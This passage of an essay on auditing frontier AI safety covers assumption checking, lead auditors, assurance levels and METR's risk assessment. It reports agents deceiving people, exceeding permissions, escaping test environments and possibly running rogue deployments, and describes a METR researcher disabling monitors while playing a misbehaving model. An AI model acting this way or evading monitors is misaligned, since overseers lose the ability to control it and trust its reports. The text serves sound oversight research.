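The developer could spend more effort on the seven or start on the three.

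| What the developer does | Chance that all ten hold, if independent |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.68 |
| Raises the checked seven from 99% to 99.9% | 0.72 |
| Raises one unchecked assumption to 99% | 0.75 |
| Raises all three to 99% | 0.90 |

Checking one neglected assumption helps more than making all seven existing checks ten times less likely to be wrong. It may also take much less work, if the assumption is something like a network connection being closed.

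Linked failures are better for the developer than separate ones when every assumption must hold, but worse when safeguards back each other up. Three independent safeguards that each work 90% of the time will all fail once in a thousand times, but if they share a single cause of failure, they will all fail one time in ten. The setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms was such a shared cause, since it turned off both blocking and logging.

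These percentages are invented, and a real developer would have trouble replacing them. Each assumption concerns one system at one time, and nobody has kept a record of how often similar assumptions prove true. To justify 99% from experience alone, with 95% confidence, someone would need to examine about 300 comparable assumptions and find no failures. Justifying 90% would still take 29. It is also hard to tell which assumptions are comparable. A misapplied filter setting, a grader with access to too much information and a test network with an open connection all involve failed assumptions, but they have little else in common.

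Without such a record, the figure for an unchecked assumption mostly measures how confident people feel. Anthropic had not thought of its contractor platforms as a route to the model, so any probability it gave for full filter coverage would have been too high. The figure for a checked assumption depends on how good the check was. Someone who counted QinetiQ's signature as a check might have entered 99% for the Nimrod.

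The chance that all ten assumptions hold is also different from the chance that the system is safe. When Anthropic's assumption about training pressure on Claude Opus 4 failed, METR still agreed, for other reasons, that the risk was very low. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to check next than for telling the public how safe a model is.

### A lead auditor

Someone needs to be responsible for the whole register. Group financial audits have dealt with a similar problem. A large company's subsidiaries may have different auditors, but under ISA 600, the international standard for group audits, one firm gives the opinion on the group's accounts and is responsible for it. That firm can use the other firms' work, but it must make sure the work is good enough.

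Brundage and colleagues proposed much the same role for frontier AI in January 2026. They expect a lead auditor to hire specialists for subjects it does not know well. The lead would be responsible for the audit's scope, assessments, conclusions and report. If the company has separately hired a security firm, the lead should still see the firm's findings and make sure the two reviews together leave nothing out. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, lets different reviewers take different sections without asking any of them to combine the results.

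A lead auditor for GPT-5 would have had all the outside testers' reports, and would have needed to know whether the versions they tested matched the one OpenAI released. The auditor would also have had a reason to ask who verified that the filters ran on all production traffic. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their scope during the work, because important problems may become apparent only then. Without that freedom, the lead auditor might discover an assumption that no one was responsible for checking and have no right to pursue it.

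The comparison with accounting has limits. Subsidiaries' accounts follow common rules, and the group auditor can add them up after removing transactions between subsidiaries. Nobody knows how to add a virology test score to the number of hours a filter resisted attack. Accountants also have established ways to decide how large an error must be to matter, while Brundage and colleagues note that AI auditors have not agreed on which changes call for a new review.

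Responsibility can also become a formality, as when a well-known firm signs a report for which a subcontractor did all the real work. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, and cite evidence that this improved results in financial auditing. Signing would deter some carelessness, though it did not in QinetiQ's case. A stronger test is to have a second auditor repeat part of the work with the same access and compare the conclusions.

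Repeating the work also helps with the lead auditor's blind spots, but only if the second auditor has a different background. Two teams with backgrounds in AI research might both overlook the same weakness in how a company hires contractors. Barrett's team got some of the same benefit with less work by having its members write down their concerns about DeepMind's safety case separately before meeting.

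### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how confident the auditor can be. They also describe what auditors at each level still have to take for granted, which is useful because audits have unchecked assumptions too. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time | Estimated cost | What the auditors cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | False statements by the company; a gap between its documents and its practice |
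| 2. Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 2, auditors check most or all of a company's safety case and repeat a sample of its internal tests. They could still have missed the contractor platforms because they assume the areas they sample are representative. At level 3, auditors may examine any of the company's systems or decisions unless there is a reason to exclude it, so they would have had a much better chance of finding the gap. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might become feasible in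 early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Several million dollars a year is little compared with what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on embedded evaluation. Skilled people are scarcer, and auditors may also refuse to audit the riskiest systems because a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earn in fees. Brundage and colleagues propose training more auditors, including academic researchers, and giving limited legal protection to those who follow good practice.

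Deep access increases the danger of leaks. Companies considering a merger already manage this danger by letting a small, separate team study confidential material in a controlled setting. AI auditors could likewise work on the company's premises with monitored computers, and different auditors could see different parts of its operations. Dividing access protects secrets better but brings back the original problem, because people who see only one part cannot check the connections. A reasonable compromise would let the lead auditor see the interfaces of all the parts, including everything each one relies on, while only specialists see the attack recipes and training methods behind them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

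The labels could themselves give false confidence. A company that passes a level 1 audit of one model may let customers think an auditor has approved the whole business. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks or protect AI companies more than people. Publishing the level alongside what the auditors could not rule out would make a misleading claim easier to spot.

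### METR's own risk assessment

In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, its own assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR took responsibility for a conclusion without starting from a company's argument. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they used the models.

METR asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether an attempt could succeed despite the companies' safeguards. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments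 to become substantially more plausible within months.

The evidence came from several kinds of work that companies usually give to different reviewers. METR assessed abilities using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It assessed motives by examining real incidents and the incentives that training had created, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or make it look finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

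To test safeguards, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks and played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. A tester hired only to attack the monitors might have stopped there and reported that they were weak. METR also considered that a model, unlike the researcher, would have to plan in writing that the monitors could read. Monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what its researcher had done.

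That conclusion depends on an assumption that had caused problems before, that models' written reasoning reveals what they are planning. METR's support for it included tests of how well models performed without writing and information about how the models work, which showed that they could not carry out long chains of reasoning any other way. The companies also attested that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, but that did not rule out accidental training, and the errors that had exposed reasoning to Anthropic's graders were accidental.

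METR made its own assessment, so it did not rely on any company's list of threats. It also said where redacted information had affected its conclusions. But METR covered only one kind of risk and did not assign anyone to check each company's other assumptions. It had listed breaking out of isolated test environments as one way agents exceeded their permissions. Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents in their cyber tests. Even if an assessor correctly identifies a dangerous tendency, the developer still has to find every place where its safety depends on containing that tendency.

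Evaluators who stay inside a company could follow up such findings. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, GovAI, a research organisation, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least once a quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. It wants evaluators to cover at least three areas, which it describes as a starting point: monitoring of internal agents, controls on what those agents may do, and model alignment. Biological filters on a contractor platform do not clearly belong to any of the three. An evaluator with employee-like access could probably obtain the network records needed to check the filters, but would need permission to look beyond the three areas.
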